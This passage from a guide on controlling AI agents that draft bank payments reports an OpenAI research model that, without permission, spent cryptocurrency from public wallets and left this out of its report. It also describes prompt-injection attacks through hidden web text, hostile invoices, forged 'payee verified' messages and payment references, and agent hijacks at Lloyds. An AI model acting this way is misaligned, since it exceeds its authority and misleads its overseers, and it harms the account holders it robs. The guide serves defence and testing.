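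Other reports describe attempted attacks or demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a test of CoralOS, software through which agents can hire other agents, against the researchers' own hostile server. The server supplied an attacker's wallet address as the payee, and CoralOS accepted it without checking who owned it.

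None of these cases involved a bank, so they are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed at one.

### Controls from draft to reconciliation

Draft-only rights come first because they leave time for every later check. The European Financial Services Round Table, a group of large financial firms, recommends a similar arrangement for irreversible actions, called two-phase commit, in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026). Software prepares and checks the whole transaction in one phase and carries it out in another. The paper also recommends idempotency keys, which are unique codes that stop a repeated request from paying twice. The example bank can use the invoice number as the key, so that the payment software refuses another draft for invoice 2207-118.

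The payment software already takes each account from the supplier file, which limits payments to known payees. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested this kind of control in a simulated bank. Contestants had competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a payment agent into sending them money. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 recent models, with and without a program that checked each transfer against fixed rules. In the three set-ups with a list of approved recipients, models without the check paid someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, although 25,370 of them included a payment to an approved recipient.

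Forged messages saying that a tool had already verified the recipient led to 112 of the 140 payments made in successful attacks, and they fooled seven of the models. They had no effect on the check, which looked up the recipient without using the conversation. Uchibeke works for the company behind the check. The test included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't show how many genuine payments the check would block. Uchibeke also cautions that approval of a recipient doesn't prove that anyone owed them the money.

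A list of known payees doesn't stop a fraudster who can get the list changed. After staff enter new bank details for a supplier, the payment software should hold payments to the new account for a few working days. During the hold, someone should phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract, not the one in the email that asked for the change. Without the call, the delay only postpones the theft. A supplier whose new details are real may have to wait a little longer, but this matters little when the bank pays after 30 days anyway.

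Each payment and the running total should also have limits. Two people should have to approve any payment above a set amount. For the example assistant, suppose this rule applies to payments over $2,500 and to the first payment into a changed account, and that the clerk who selected the invoice cannot be either approver. Both approvers must be people rather than agents because, as Mao and colleagues note, one attack might mislead every agent that runs on the same model.

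The last control is reconciliation, which means comparing actual payments with the ledger, the orders and the delivery records. Staff or software with no connection to the assistant should do this every day, because an agent's account of its work can be incomplete. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that needed tokens to test an app on a practice version of the Ethereum network. It had no permission to spend any. It checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. The tokens had little real value. The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it 91 days later during an audit of old runs.

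### The most that can leave before anyone notices

Let c be the limit per payment, r the number of payments an hour, and T the hours until someone notices and stops them. The largest possible loss is

L = c × r × T

With a limit of $5,000, 20 payments an hour and six hours to detection, L = 5,000 × 20 × 6 = $600,000.

A cumulative limit of $50,000 a day cuts the possible loss to $50,000 in one day. An attacker paying out $100,000 an hour would reach the limit in 30 minutes, so detection would reduce the loss further only if it happened sooner.

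If a $50,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an attack from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. could take $50,000 before midnight and another $50,000 after it. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours would hold that attack to $50,000 in total. But a daily limit doesn't cap the total loss from a theft that continues unnoticed. If a bank took 91 days to notice, as OpenAI did, the total could reach 91 × $50,000 = $4.55 million.

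The limit also restricts legitimate payments. Suppose 160 of the assistant's 200 daily invoices become drafts and the rest go to clerks. A $50,000 daily limit covers the 160 only if they average $312.50 or less. A bank with larger bills needs a higher limit or a rule that lets two people raise it for the day.

The payment software has to enforce these limits itself and count every agent's drafted payments toward the same limits. If each agent had its own limits, an attacker who reached three agents could take three times as much.

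### How splitting defeats a threshold

A threshold on single payments is easy to avoid. If two people have to approve anything above h, an attacker can move an amount A without ever involving a second person by making

n = ⌈A ÷ h⌉

payments, where the brackets mean rounding up. With h = $2,500 and A = $24,000, n is 10. Ten payments of $2,400 each need only one approver, and the total is less than half the daily limit.

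To catch split payments, the bank should also apply the approval threshold to each supplier's total. If two people must approve any payment that takes a supplier's 30-day total above $2,500, a second $2,400 payment needs both approvals. Payments to regular suppliers would constantly trigger this rule, so the bank should set each supplier's threshold a little above its usual monthly total. An attacker could still spread the money across several suppliers' accounts, in which case the overall daily limit would have to cap the loss. Mao and colleagues find that the most damaging campaigns are often slow ones in which each step looks plausible, and that tools for monitoring agents over days or weeks are still immature.

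In the example design, every invoice also has to match an approved order. An outsider would need ten matching orders, but a dishonest employee in purchasing could create them.

### One reviewer's day

If checking a draft properly takes three minutes, one reviewer needs 480 minutes to check 160 drafts, a full eight-hour day with no breaks. Requiring two people to check every draft would double the total to 16 hours of reviewer time.

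The bank therefore has to decide which drafts people see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate where fixed rules refuse dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The FSB also proposes matching human oversight to a system's importance, risk and autonomy, but doesn't set amounts.

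For the example assistant, the day might look like this:

| Drafts | Number | Approvers | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $250, matching the order and the delivery record | 120 | None | None |
| Over $250 and up to $2,500 | 30 | One | 90 minutes |
| Over $2,500, or the first payment to a changed account | 10 | Two | 60 minutes |

Review time falls from 480 minutes to 150, but the bank accepts that up to 120 × $250 = $30,000 a day can leave without anyone checking it. Attackers who learn the rule will target the first row, so these payments need their own cumulative limit.

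### Approving without checking

Reviewers often approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and they allowed 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40.3%). A third of the group let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

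They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. A payment reviewer working at that pace would finish 160 drafts in 21 minutes.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but participants still approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. Sorting the drafts gives the example bank's reviewers time to check them but doesn't ensure that they do.

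Yan's participants were members of the public with no money at stake, and finance staff may do better. But reports from people who use agents at work describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information to judge.

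Adding a second approver helps less than it would if the two people's mistakes were independent. If each independently misses 40% of bad drafts, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot. In Yan's study, 88% of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% approved a public post about the user's trip. If those participants had been paired at random, both people in a pair would have approved about 20% of the excessive actions. If both approvers rely on the same misleading summary, they could both miss close to 40% of bad drafts.

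A bank can test how well its reviewers catch bad payment drafts by mixing in false ones that the payment software will never release. It needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches all 30 false drafts in a test could still plausibly miss up to 10% of bad drafts.

### What belongs on the approval screen

A reviewer can only catch problems that the approval screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an agent's action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain. The tenth payment of $2,400 looks as normal as the first unless the reviewer also sees the previous nine.

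The screen should take each fact from the system that holds the original record:

| What the reviewer needs | Where the screen gets it |
|---|---|
| Supplier's name and account, and when the account last changed | Supplier file |
| Exact amount and payment date | Draft in the payment queue |
| Approved maximum | Purchasing software |
| What arrived, and who recorded it | Delivery record |
| What the supplier wrote | Original invoice, as an image without active links |
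| Recent payments to this supplier | Ledger |
| How much of today's limit is left | Payment software |

The approval screen can show the values that the isolated reader extracted beside the original invoice, so the reviewer can compare them. The screen should omit the model's summary or place it below the records with a clear label. A forged line such as "payee verified" can pass from the invoice into the summary and may mislead the reviewer, as it misled the models in Uchibeke's test. A summary can also omit something important, as the OpenAI model's report did.

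*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing people whether they can undo an action. For a payment, this could mean showing the latest time the bank can still cancel it. At 11:55, a payment that nobody can cancel after noon deserves more attention than one due next week.

The payment can also change after someone approves it. Research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls this "approval laundering". The approval should lapse if the payment changes, as it does in Jing's system.

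## Decide how customers' own AI agents may connect

The example assistant belongs to the bank, so the bank decides what it reads, which tools it has and who approves its payments. The bank has none of those controls over a customer's own assistant. Consumer agents such as Meta's Muse can carry out tasks on websites. A customer who wants help with money can give one a bank username and password, and the bank then sees a valid login.

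The same assistant may also read the customer's email and browse the web. A hostile email, which the bank could not filter, could lead it to make a transfer, much as a hostile invoice could lead the example assistant to queue a payment.

Customers can also connect an assistant through open banking, without sharing a password. With the customer's permission, the bank lets an approved company fetch the customer's data through an interface made for software. The bank gives each company its own credential, usually an access token, and can limit what the company can access with it.

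### What US banks said in October 2026

In one week of October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments the agents authorise.

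Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has given the only figures for blocked attempts. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports 10 to 20 a week for each major agent, and on 28 October Wurster spoke of 30 to 50 for a particular agent. Attempts may have grown in between, but both figures were rough and exclude any agent that Schwab mistook for a customer.

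The more alarming claims come from unnamed sources. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, that large banks had detected outside agents inside customer accounts, that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres. One executive said the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent at all, which also makes it hard to know whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

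Two people then confirmed the blocking to Reuters, but the claim about agents acting independently still comes only from Axios's sources. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither report confirmed that customers lost money.

Sources told Mills that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both can be true, since a bank can block agents before any cause trouble. The word "rogue" also has more than one meaning. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, uses it for an AI system that goes beyond what its user or developer intended, whereas Wurster applies it to agents that try to log in for a client. An assistant that uses a customer's password and does exactly what the customer asked is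 rogue only in Wurster's sense.

### Four choices for the bank

Suppose a customer of the example bank has $8,000 in checking and $20,000 in savings. The bank could block the customer's AI agent, let the customer share a password with the agent, offer it read-only access, or let the customer authorize it to make limited payments. In the last case, suppose the customer permits payments of up to $500 a month to five named companies.

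| Choice | What a stolen credential reaches | How the bank recognises the agent | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block agents | Up to $28,000 and all records, if the customer has shared a password and the bank misses the login | By its network address and behaviour, with errors | The bank refuses the login, and the customer changes the password |
| Allow shared passwords | Up to $28,000, all records and the account settings | Often it can't | The customer changes the password |
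| Offer read-only access | Balances and transactions in the accounts the customer chose | By the credential it issued to the agent's operator | The customer or the bank cancels that connection |
| Allow delegated payments | Up to $500 a month, to the five companies, plus any records the customer included | By the operator's credential and a record of the customer's permission | The customer or the bank cancels the permission, but payments already made may be final |

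The $28,000 is an upper limit, because the bank's ordinary transfer limits and fraud checks still apply.

Blocking depends on telling software from people, and even a very accurate detector would stop many genuine customers. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) cites Bank of America data showing that customers open their banking app about twice every three days. At that rate, the example bank's 800,000 customers would log in about 3.7 million times a week. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of those logins and correctly flagged 50 by agents, the share of flagged logins that came from agents would be

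50 ÷ (50 + 3,700,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1.3%

The bank could ask customers to confirm flagged logins on their phones instead of refusing them. This would help genuine customers, but a customer who wants their assistant to log in will confirm. The call centre needs the same rules as the website, or an agent that can't log in could call instead.

Shared passwords are the worst choice because they let the agent do everything the customer can and put many customers' passwords in one place. If 50,000 of the example bank's customers used the same assistant, a breach of the company behind it could expose all 50,000 accounts. The bank might not know which accounts those were, because it had seen only ordinary logins. It might then have to make all 800,000 customers change their passwords. With separate tokens, it could list the 50,000 connections and cancel them together, as Salesloft and Salesforce did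 with Drift's tokens.

Akoya (2026), which sells data-access services to financial firms, says a bank should know who runs an agent, on whose authority it acts, what limits it has and how to revoke its access. It concludes that shared passwords don't give a bank this information. Akoya has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is sound, because logging in with a password proves only that someone knows the password.

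### Read-only access at Schwab and Citigroup

Schwab is building a connection through MCP that would let a client's chosen AI model look up balances and do research. Schwab controls the sign-in and doesn't let the model move money. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that a limited trial began with one model, and that Schwab plans to add more models and clients in the coming months.

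International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from MCP. The protocol works just as well with tools that make payments, so a bank can't assume an MCP connection is read-only.

A firm that wants to give agents read-only access has to block trades, changes of address and new payees as well as transfers. An agent that can trade but not withdraw could still lose a client's savings on bad investments. A thief could also use it to buy a little-traded stock that the thief already owns, then sell their own shares at the higher price. Wurster said that some Schwab clients already trade through language models and software interfaces, and that the practice is growing. Schwab's connection to Claude for Financial Advisors, an Anthropic product, is read-only, according to Cohen.

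Citigroup's customers can give certain open-banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information. If an assistant gets its data through such a provider, the bank can identify the provider but may not know which assistant sent the request. The bank's contract should therefore require the provider to include the assistant's name with every request. Otherwise, the bank could block one bad assistant only by disconnecting every app that uses the provider.

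Read-only access limits theft of money but not theft of data. Cancelling a connection stops new requests but doesn't delete the copies the assistant's operator already holds. Those copies may be extensive, because software checks accounts far more often than people do. Advisor Perspectives quotes a July 2025 memo in which a JPMorgan employee complained that data services fetched customers' information several times a day, even when the customers weren't using the app. A bank can reduce the exposure by limiting how far back an agent can read and how often it can request data.

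The data feed can also carry an attack. Anyone who can send the customer one cent may be able to put an instruction in the payment reference, and the customer's assistant will read it along with the other transactions. If the assistant can send email, the instruction might make it leak the customer's balances. The bank can mark references as outside text or leave them out, but it can't control what the assistant does next.

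### Payments under delegated authority

To delegate payments safely, the bank needs a record of what the customer has allowed. The process could work like this:

1. The assistant sends the customer to the bank's own sign-in page, so it never receives the password.
2. The bank shows who runs the assistant. The customer chooses an account, the permitted payees, a limit and an end date.
3. The bank stores these choices and issues a credential that works only for that assistant.
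4. The bank's payment software checks every request against the stored choices and refuses anything outside them.
5. The customer can see the permission in the bank's app and cancel it there.

A thief who stole the credential could then send at most $500 a month, and only to the customer's electricity company and four others. The thief would gain little from this, though it would still be a nuisance for the customer.

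Robinhood, another brokerage, already allows more than this. According to Cohen, the company announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction. Customers' protection therefore depends on the limits they set beforehand and on Robinhood's own checks.

A more cautious bank could let the agent prepare payments but require the customer to approve each one in the bank's app. This is the example assistant's draft-only arrangement, with the customer as the approver. It suits rent or a large bill better than a dozen small purchases a day, because people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

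### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A banking industry source told Reuters that a transaction can't be considered unauthorised if the customer shared the login, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has also warned customers of a "liability transfer" when they give agents access.

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, largely supports this view. If a customer gives someone a password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the customer's instructions. But its examples are family members and co-workers, and it is less clear how the rule applies to an AI agent that misreads a request or follows a hostile email.

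But if a thief steals the password from the assistant's operator, the bank would probably have to refund most of the loss, because the customer never gave the thief the password. The bank could end up paying for a breach at a company with which it has no contract, which is a good reason to oppose shared passwords, whatever its other motives.

Several banks are trying to settle more of this by contract. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are revising their terms to clarify liability and restrict automated access. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. The developers' involvement matters because a bank's terms with its customers don't bind the company that runs the agent. Those terms also can't remove rights that federal law gives customers.

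Delegated authority would make many disputes easier to resolve. If an assistant with a $500 limit pays $900, the record shows that the bank should have refused the payment. If the assistant pays $150 to the wrong one of the five companies, the bank followed its instructions, and the dispute is mainly between the customer and the assistant's operator. With a shared password, the bank would have only a record of the customer's login in either case.

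### Are banks also protecting their deposits?

Customers have a reasonable claim to use their own data and to choose who helps them manage their money. Banks already accept part of this claim by giving budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access, Mills notes. Mills also notes that several executives expect customers to want agents, but demand is hard to judge. Wurster says few clients are interested, while PYMNTS reports that 37% of AI "power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing finances. That figure covers enthusiasts, so it is weak evidence about most customers.

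Critics suspect that banks also want to keep cheap deposits. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which assistants move idle cash to whichever account pays most. Pan reports that some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%, while the average checking account paid about 0.1%. The customer with $8,000 would earn $264 to $400 a year instead of $8. If all 800,000 customers of the example bank had that much in checking, matching the 3.3% rate to keep them would cost the bank about $205 million more a year.

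Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, calls the fear that agents will move deposits "completely overdone", because customers can already move their money online very quickly. But many don't bother, and an assistant would do it for them. Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, suggests in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that banks hesitate partly because of this friction. Albu reports that US lenders have themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits. Large, sudden withdrawals could also make it harder for banks to fund loans, so protecting deposits is partly in the public interest.

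Security alone can justify the restrictions on shared passwords. Banks' motive for refusing transfers is less clear, because a bank worried about fraud and a bank worried about losing deposits would both refuse them. JPMorgan's plan for its own "Smart Cash" sweep, which PYMNTS mentions, is consistent with either motive. A better test will be whether banks let an outside agent prepare a transfer to a higher-interest account for the customer to approve in the bank's app. Customer approval would meet most of the security objection, so a bank that still refused would need another reason.

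### US rules and payment standards

US law on access to financial data is unsettled. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a "personal financial data rights" rule that strongly favoured financial-technology firms. In 2025 the bureau began to rewrite the rule, and a federal court stopped it from enforcing the 2024 version while it did so. EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* describes this as the Trump administration withdrawing the rule, and reports that JPMorgan then introduced fees for access to customers' data. A bank should check the bureau's current position before designing a connection. While no rule is in force, access depends largely on contracts between banks and data companies, and a small assistant developer has little power to negotiate one.

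Congress is still debating who should be liable for agents' actions, according to Digital Trends. The software vendor OvationCXM describes a draft bill that would require online platforms with at least 50 million users to open their interfaces to outside agents. The bill may change or never pass, so it is a weak basis for a bank's plans.

Technology companies and card networks have begun to publish standards for payments by agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the customer digitally signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from the same year, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognise the agent. Both deal mainly with purchases, and neither requires a bank to let an agent into a customer's account. Business Today's report suggests that large banks will keep refusing agents' transactions until the industry has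 a secure, common way to verify them.

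## Test, monitor and shut down

The example bank has reduced the assistant's access, blocked its direct connections to outside networks, prevented text in invoices from determining its actions and capped its payments. Any of these controls can fail because of a wrong setting, a forgotten account or a later change. The bank therefore has to test its own system by attacking it, monitor it while it runs and practise shutting it down.

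### Testing the whole system

Tests of the model alone would miss many of the failures described so far. EchoLeak worked because a Teams service fetched any web address it received, and the Drift intruder never needed the model. A fuller test could run like this:

1. **Copy the whole system.** The copy goes in the testing zone with invented data. It needs the same model version, tool descriptions, permissions, firewall rules and approval screen as the real system, and payment software that stops just before sending money.
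2. **Define failure in advance.** The bank lists the outcomes it won't accept, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or a record leaving the bank. In its June draft, the FSB generally prefers thresholds that firms set before they see any results, though it accepts that this may be harder for agents.
3. **Plant markers.** A marker is a harmless invented item with no legitimate use, such as a supplier that doesn't exist or the password to an empty account. Each system gets its own, so testers who find one in an outgoing message know where it came from. A search for the exact marker misses encoded or split text, so a marker password is a better trap, because an alarm can go off whenever anyone tries it.
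4. **Let testers adapt.** They should know how the filters and rules work, see the result of each attempt and try again.
5. **Replace the model with a person.** In some tests, a tester writes the tool calls directly, as if an injection had taken full control. The policy engine, tokens, firewalls and payment limits should still stop every forbidden action. A model that resists most attacks can hide faults in these controls for months.
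6. **Count completed harm as well as suspicious text.** Testers should also count how many genuine invoices the system fails to process.
7. **Repeat the tests after every change.** PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the FSB's final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they get new tools or prompts.

Suppose testers send the example assistant 300 hostile invoices, with these invented results:

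| Stage the attack reached | Invoices |
|---|---|
| The reader returned a false value | 24 |
| The software created a false draft | 3 |
| The payment software would have released the money | 1 |

The attack succeeded against the model 8% of the time but would have cost the bank money only 0.3% of the time. The bank needs the second figure to measure the harm and the first to see how heavily it relies on its later controls. A scan for suspicious text might have missed the one costly invoice, since a false amount looks like any other number.

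The FSB's final report describes tests at a large life insurer which found that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that one agent tried to delete data files. Permissions that block such attempts greatly reduce the damage.

Agents that work together also need to be tested together. The FSB's draft suggests doing this before and after launch, and limiting agents' contact with outside systems until the firm is confident they can handle it safely. In one of its examples, a firm bars an agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to talk it into exceeding its limits.

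### How many attempts are enough

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. As before, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt. The highest rate still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 300 attempted attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 1%. A system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20.

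| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success in 300 attempts raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the bank then fixes the weakness, it needs a new set of attempts, because the other 299 results came from the system before the fix. The new set must include attacks that the people who wrote the fix haven't seen.

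The attempts also have to differ from one another. If testers write 30 attacks and send each one ten times, the 300 results may teach them little more than 30 would. In the worst case, where all ten copies of each attack give the same result, the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Even 3,000 varied attempts cover only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of, so the calculation can't account for methods invented later. This is a good reason to spend part of the testing budget on the controls outside the model. No practical number of tests can show that a model will ignore every hostile invoice, but a firewall rule normally treats identical requests identically, so one well-chosen test can show whether it blocks a particular connection.

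### What Lloyds reported about its own tests

Few banks have described attacks on their own agents. Lloyds Banking Group's security director, Manija Poulatova, and its head of security data and AI, Kirsty Montignani, did so at a security conference in June. Steelwise's *What Lloyds Bank actually does when it deploys an AI agent* summarises their talk.

Lloyds ran automated attacks on agents across hundreds of projects. It based the attacks on the ten main risks for agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Montignani told the audience, "We did see evidence of agent hijack", meaning that an attack had got an agent to use its authority for the attacker's purposes.

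Lloyds' agents can call only digitally signed tools and can't create new ones. The bank keeps a catalogue of every agent with its purpose, tools and owner, and configures its infrastructure to reject any agent that isn't listed. Each agent has its own identity so that staff can isolate it and shut it down. Every accountable owner, including security and compliance, must approve an agent before it goes live.

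The account from Steelwise, a consultancy that sells AI security help to small firms, is useful evidence that agents can be hijacked at a large bank with a serious testing programme. Steelwise gives no success rate, so the account is poor evidence of how often this happens. Steelwise also doesn't say what the hijacked agents could reach or whether other controls stopped them from doing harm.

### What to record for each action

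If a test or a real attack succeeds, investigators have to reconstruct what happened. The host and policy engine should therefore write a record for every action, whether the engine allows it or not. For one payment draft, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Clerk 31 selected invoice 2207-118 at 10:02 | Whether anyone asked for the action |
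| Content source | Email from supplier 2207, with the invoice's hash | Which outside text could have influenced it |
| Identity | The assistant, acting for clerk 31 under token number 88120 | Whose rights the software used |
| Tool | Payment draft tool, version 4 | Which program acted |
| Arguments | Invoice 2207-118, $4,300, due 3 December | Exactly what the tool was told to do |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 12 | Which rule let it through |
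| Approver | Two named employees, at 14:10 and 14:25 | Who checked the payment |

The record should also give the model version and the token's reference number, but never the token itself, since anyone who could read the log could then use the token. Storing the invoice's hash and a link to the original is safer than copying every document into the log, because a log full of customers' details would be another database to protect.

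The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point and how it interprets success. This record can help staff follow what the agent did, but it isn't proof, because the draft also cites research in which a model's stated steps may differ from the ones it used. Records of tool calls and policy decisions are stronger evidence because ordinary software produces them.

The records belong in the separate, add-only log zone. The host should write each record before it carries out the action, and refuse the action if the write fails. Otherwise an attacker could disable the log and then act without being recorded.

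Investigators may need old records. OpenAI's cryptocurrency case took 91 days to come to light, so a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed it. The example assistant processes 200 invoices a day with six recorded actions each, which makes 1,200 records a day, or 438,000 a year. That is few enough to keep for several years.

### Which patterns should raise an alarm

A large bank produces too many logs for people to read. Lloyds generates 7 billion log lines a year, about 19 million a day, so an alarm that wrongly flagged one line in 100,000 would go off about 190 times a day. Alarms work better when they are triggered by events that should never or almost never happen.

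| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marker appears in outgoing traffic, or someone tries a marker password | Data theft | Stop the assistant automatically |
| The assistant requests a supplier the clerk didn't select | Hostile instruction or software fault | Stop the assistant automatically |
| Someone uses the assistant's credential from an unfamiliar machine | Stolen credential | Revoke it automatically |
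| An action has no matching request, or records stop arriving | Intruder or broken logging | Stop the assistant automatically |
| Several drafts for one supplier fall just below the approval threshold | Split payments | Hold them for a person to check |
| A reviewer approves every draft within seconds | Approval without checking | Have a manager investigate |

The FSB's draft similarly recommends watching for agents that query databases or customer records beyond what the task requires, and for people who approve everything an agent proposes.

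The most serious alarms have to stop the agent without waiting for a person, since a theft like the one at Cloudflare takes only minutes. Automatic stops also let an attacker disrupt the bank by setting off false alarms. That risk is acceptable for supplier payments, where an hour's delay rarely matters. A bank might choose differently for an agent that screens card payments for fraud, because every minute of downtime affects customers in shops.

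### Why stopping the model is not enough

If the bank switches off the model at 10:00, the model makes no new tool requests. But a false draft it created at 9:50 can still go out at noon. A scheduled job it set up will still run, and whoever holds a stolen token can still open the ledger. Another agent may still be working through a task the model gave it. If the model keeps a memory between sessions, a hostile instruction stored there will still be present when the bank switches the model back on.

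The intruders in the Drift and LiteLLM attacks used stolen tokens and malware, so switching off a model would not have stopped either attack. The FSB's draft definition of a "kill switch" includes both a complete shutdown and a gradual change from automatic to human operation.

### Containment, step by step

The order below suits the example assistant. Separate teams can work on several steps at once.

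1. **Stop new actions.** One switch in the policy engine refuses every call from the assistant, including calls for tasks already under way. At least two people on each shift should have the authority to use it without asking a manager.
2. **Revoke tokens.** This covers access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys, including every copy on the map of the breach. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a 15-minute token may keep working until it expires.
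3. **Cut network paths.** Firewalls block the assistant's machines from the internal systems and the model provider. Staff also have to close existing connections, since a new rule may apply only to new ones. Administrators still need their own network, and records still need a path to the log zone.
4. **Find processes the agent started.** These may include scheduled jobs, scripts, other agents, new accounts and email-forwarding rules. Staff should check each system directly as well as the logs. The Salesloft intruder added a guest user, and revoking Drift's tokens would not have removed that user. The example assistant has no permission to start processes, so finding one would suggest that the breach goes beyond the assistant.
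5. **Hold pending payments.** The hold has to include payments that people have already approved. If 600 are waiting and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 30 hours, so staff should start with those due soonest. If the next payment run is minutes away, this step comes first.
6. **Preserve records.** Staff copy the logs, the model's inputs, the tool descriptions and the settings before anyone rebuilds a machine. Turning a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. It is usually better to disconnect the machine and leave it on until someone has copied the memory.
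7. **Move the work to a tested fallback.** Clerks process invoices by hand, starting with those due that day. If about 200 are due and each takes six minutes, they need 20 hours, or three people for most of a day. They should first compare the supplier file with a copy from before the breach, or they may pay an account that the attacker put there.

A drill should time every step, because with the payment limits used earlier, an attacker could reach the daily limit in 30 minutes.

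The fallback can't depend on systems the attacker may have damaged. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which uses systems entirely independent of the main ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a report based on Reuters' sources. Such systems are expensive to build and maintain, so a bank probably wouldn't build one just for supplier invoices. If it already had one for payments, the assistant's fallback could use it.

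Before restarting the assistant, the bank should find out how the attack worked, replace any credentials the attacker could have copied, and add the attack to its test set. The bank can first give it read-only access, then restore its permission to draft payments after the assistant's logs have looked normal for a few days.

### What supervisors are asking

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have been questioning banks about agents. Sources told Reuters in October that the questions went to large, mid-size and smaller banks, some in writing and some in conversation. The example bank could answer the main questions with records it already has.

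| Regulators' question | Evidence the bank could give |
|---|---|
| What limits apply to agents? | The list of permissions, firewall rules and payment limits |
| How does the bank monitor and approve their actions? | Alarm rules, approval records and reviewers' results on false drafts |
| Can it track and audit their decisions? | The full record of any payment the supervisor picks |
| What stops an agent from exceeding its authority? | Results of the tests in which a person replaced the model |
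| Do people remain involved in key decisions? | Approval thresholds and the time reviewers spend on each draft |
| How can the bank shut an agent down? | The timed record of its latest drill |

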